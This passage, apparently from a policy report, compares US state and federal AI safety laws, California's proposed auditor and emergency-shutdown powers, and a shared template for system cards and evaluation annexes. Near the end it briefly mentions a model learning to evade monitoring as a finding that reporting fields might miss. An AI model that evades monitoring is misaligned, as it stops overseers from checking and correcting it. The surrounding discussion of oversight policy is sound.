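| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer discloses how far it used outsiders |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar disclosure |
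| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Required, with annual audits from 2028 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Bill | Similar disclosure to SB 53 |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Bill | Required |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Includes a scheme for independent verification organisations |

New York brought its law closer to California's by adopting SB 53's thresholds for training computation and revenue, and by dropping plans for compulsory outside evaluation and a ban on deploying models that posed too much risk. A system card written for California should therefore meet most of New York's requirements. The states still differ on incident reports, which New York requires within 72 hours and California usually within 15 days, but developers file those separately.

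CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards California's text once it had become less controversial. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But Illinois kept the outside evaluation that California had dropped, so a state can start from SB 53 and still require more.

The Illinois audits will add a document that the card and annex can't replace. A developer could give the auditor the test records it used for its other reports, but it couldn't write the auditor's conclusions. Under SB 315, outside evaluators must produce a report and identify where the developer has failed to comply, and they can face penalties themselves. CSIS warns that such duties might discourage independent researchers from doing this work. The risk is greatest for small organisations, which are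 less able to absorb a penalty.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach shared by the three enacted laws, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument, like similar defences of SB 53 and the Code, supports flexible tests more than flexible reporting.

### California's recommendations

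On 18 November 2026, California proposed much stricter rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit AI systems that design their own successors.

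Several California proposals would affect evaluation reports. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would set transparency standards that refer to national and international ones, license outside auditors, and consider assigning those auditors to companies. Developers would have to disclose how much computation they use to automate AI development and report critical incidents within 48 hours.

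The auditors would also give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. California would then have a confidential source of detail about evaluations, as the EU does now. The EU gets this detail mainly from the developer's own account, with outside reports attached where available, while California would get it from the auditor, so a company could not simply send the same annex to both.

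The reports could still share a format. If California's standards referred to the Code's requirements on elicitation and validity, an auditor could check compliance once and report the results in fields that both governments recognised. If California wrote its own definitions, the developer might have to run some tests twice, which would cost far more than writing about them twice.

None of this is law. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). SB 53 lost many of its stricter requirements in the legislature, so developers have little reason to redesign their reports yet.

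### Federal proposals

A federal law could replace the state requirements with one American report. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, uses the same basic elements as the state laws. CSIS reports that the draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years. The Trump administration also wants Congress to override state laws, and in December 2025 it ordered that a task force be created to challenge them in court.

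The effect on evaluation reports would depend on what replaced the state laws. Under Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, developers would publish system cards summarising their testing, evaluation procedures, results and mitigations. SB 53 doesn't require developers to describe their methods, so a law like this would give the public more information than California's does, as long as a one-sentence summary wasn't enough to comply.

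A federal version of SB 53 would simplify compliance without adding much information. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Overriding state laws would also prevent Illinois or California from testing mandatory audits while the federal rule was in force. Since Congress can't change the AI Act, companies that sell in Europe would still need the annex.

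### For and against one template

Supporters of a common template usually cite cost first. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that if five or ten more states adopt their own definitions of a frontier model, developers could face a dozen different sets of rules. It suggests that states align their definitions with the same national and international standards, possibly using SB 53 as a model.

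Companies with billions of dollars in revenue can afford the paperwork, but the people who ran the tests probably have little time for it, because they are busiest just before a release. Writing up the same result several times can also lead to errors, since a developer may correct a score in one document but not in another.

A common template would also make results easier to compare, though it wouldn't make different tests equivalent. Anthropic and Meta both used Cybench, but they allowed different numbers of attempts and answers. A template would have put those rules beside the scores, so readers wouldn't have to search two long cards to learn that the results weren't directly comparable.

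The main danger is that the template lowers the standard of disclosure, because its drafters could include only what every regime requires instead of everything that any regime requires. The EU and California requirements overlap on a summary of risks, results, outside involvement and some safeguards, which the fictional Company A covered in 71 words. CSIS describes the measures with the widest support as a "minimum common denominator", and New York's retreat from stricter rules shows how a legislature can settle for such a minimum.

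Splitting the report into a card and an annex could make this worse. A cautious lawyer might move every optional detail from the card to the annex to reduce the risk of the developer being accused of misleading the public. The developer would still comply with the Code, and probably with SB 53, but outside researchers would lose evidence they can read today.

A template can include more than the legal minimum. METR's imaginary developer aims to meet or exceed both sets of rules, and Stelling and colleagues found public documents relevant to most of the Code's draft safety measures before the law applied. Companies could keep publishing that material, and customers and critics would notice if a 200-page card shrank to ten pages. But some developers still published late or said little in 2025 despite these pressures. A legal minimum for describing methods would be more reliable than such pressure,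 particularly for companies that don't depend on a reputation for openness.

Boilerplate is another risk. METR released its example into the public domain, so companies could all copy the same paragraph promising rigorous elicitation without saying what their testers did. Specific fields make this harder, because a general promise doesn't state how many attempts the model had at each exercise. They also make omissions easy to see. In Reuel and colleagues' database, the documentation for the median benchmark was 10.7% complete. A regulator could require a reason for each blank field, while leaving space for findings that the fields don't cover, such as a model learning to evade monitoring.

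The last objection is that the public and readers with confidential access need different information. Reuel and colleagues partly address this by presenting the same record differently to researchers and policymakers. This helps readers with different expertise, but both groups see public evidence, so a developer would also need to add levels of access.

For example, the developer could keep one record for a set of hacking exercises. It could mark the number of exercises, the attempts at each, the tools, the treatment of refusals and the score as public, and the exercises themselves and the transcripts as confidential. The card and annex would both draw on this record, so a correction to the score would appear in both. The developer would still have to write the AI Office a longer case for release, because it can't explain why a safety margin is wide enough just by filling in fields.
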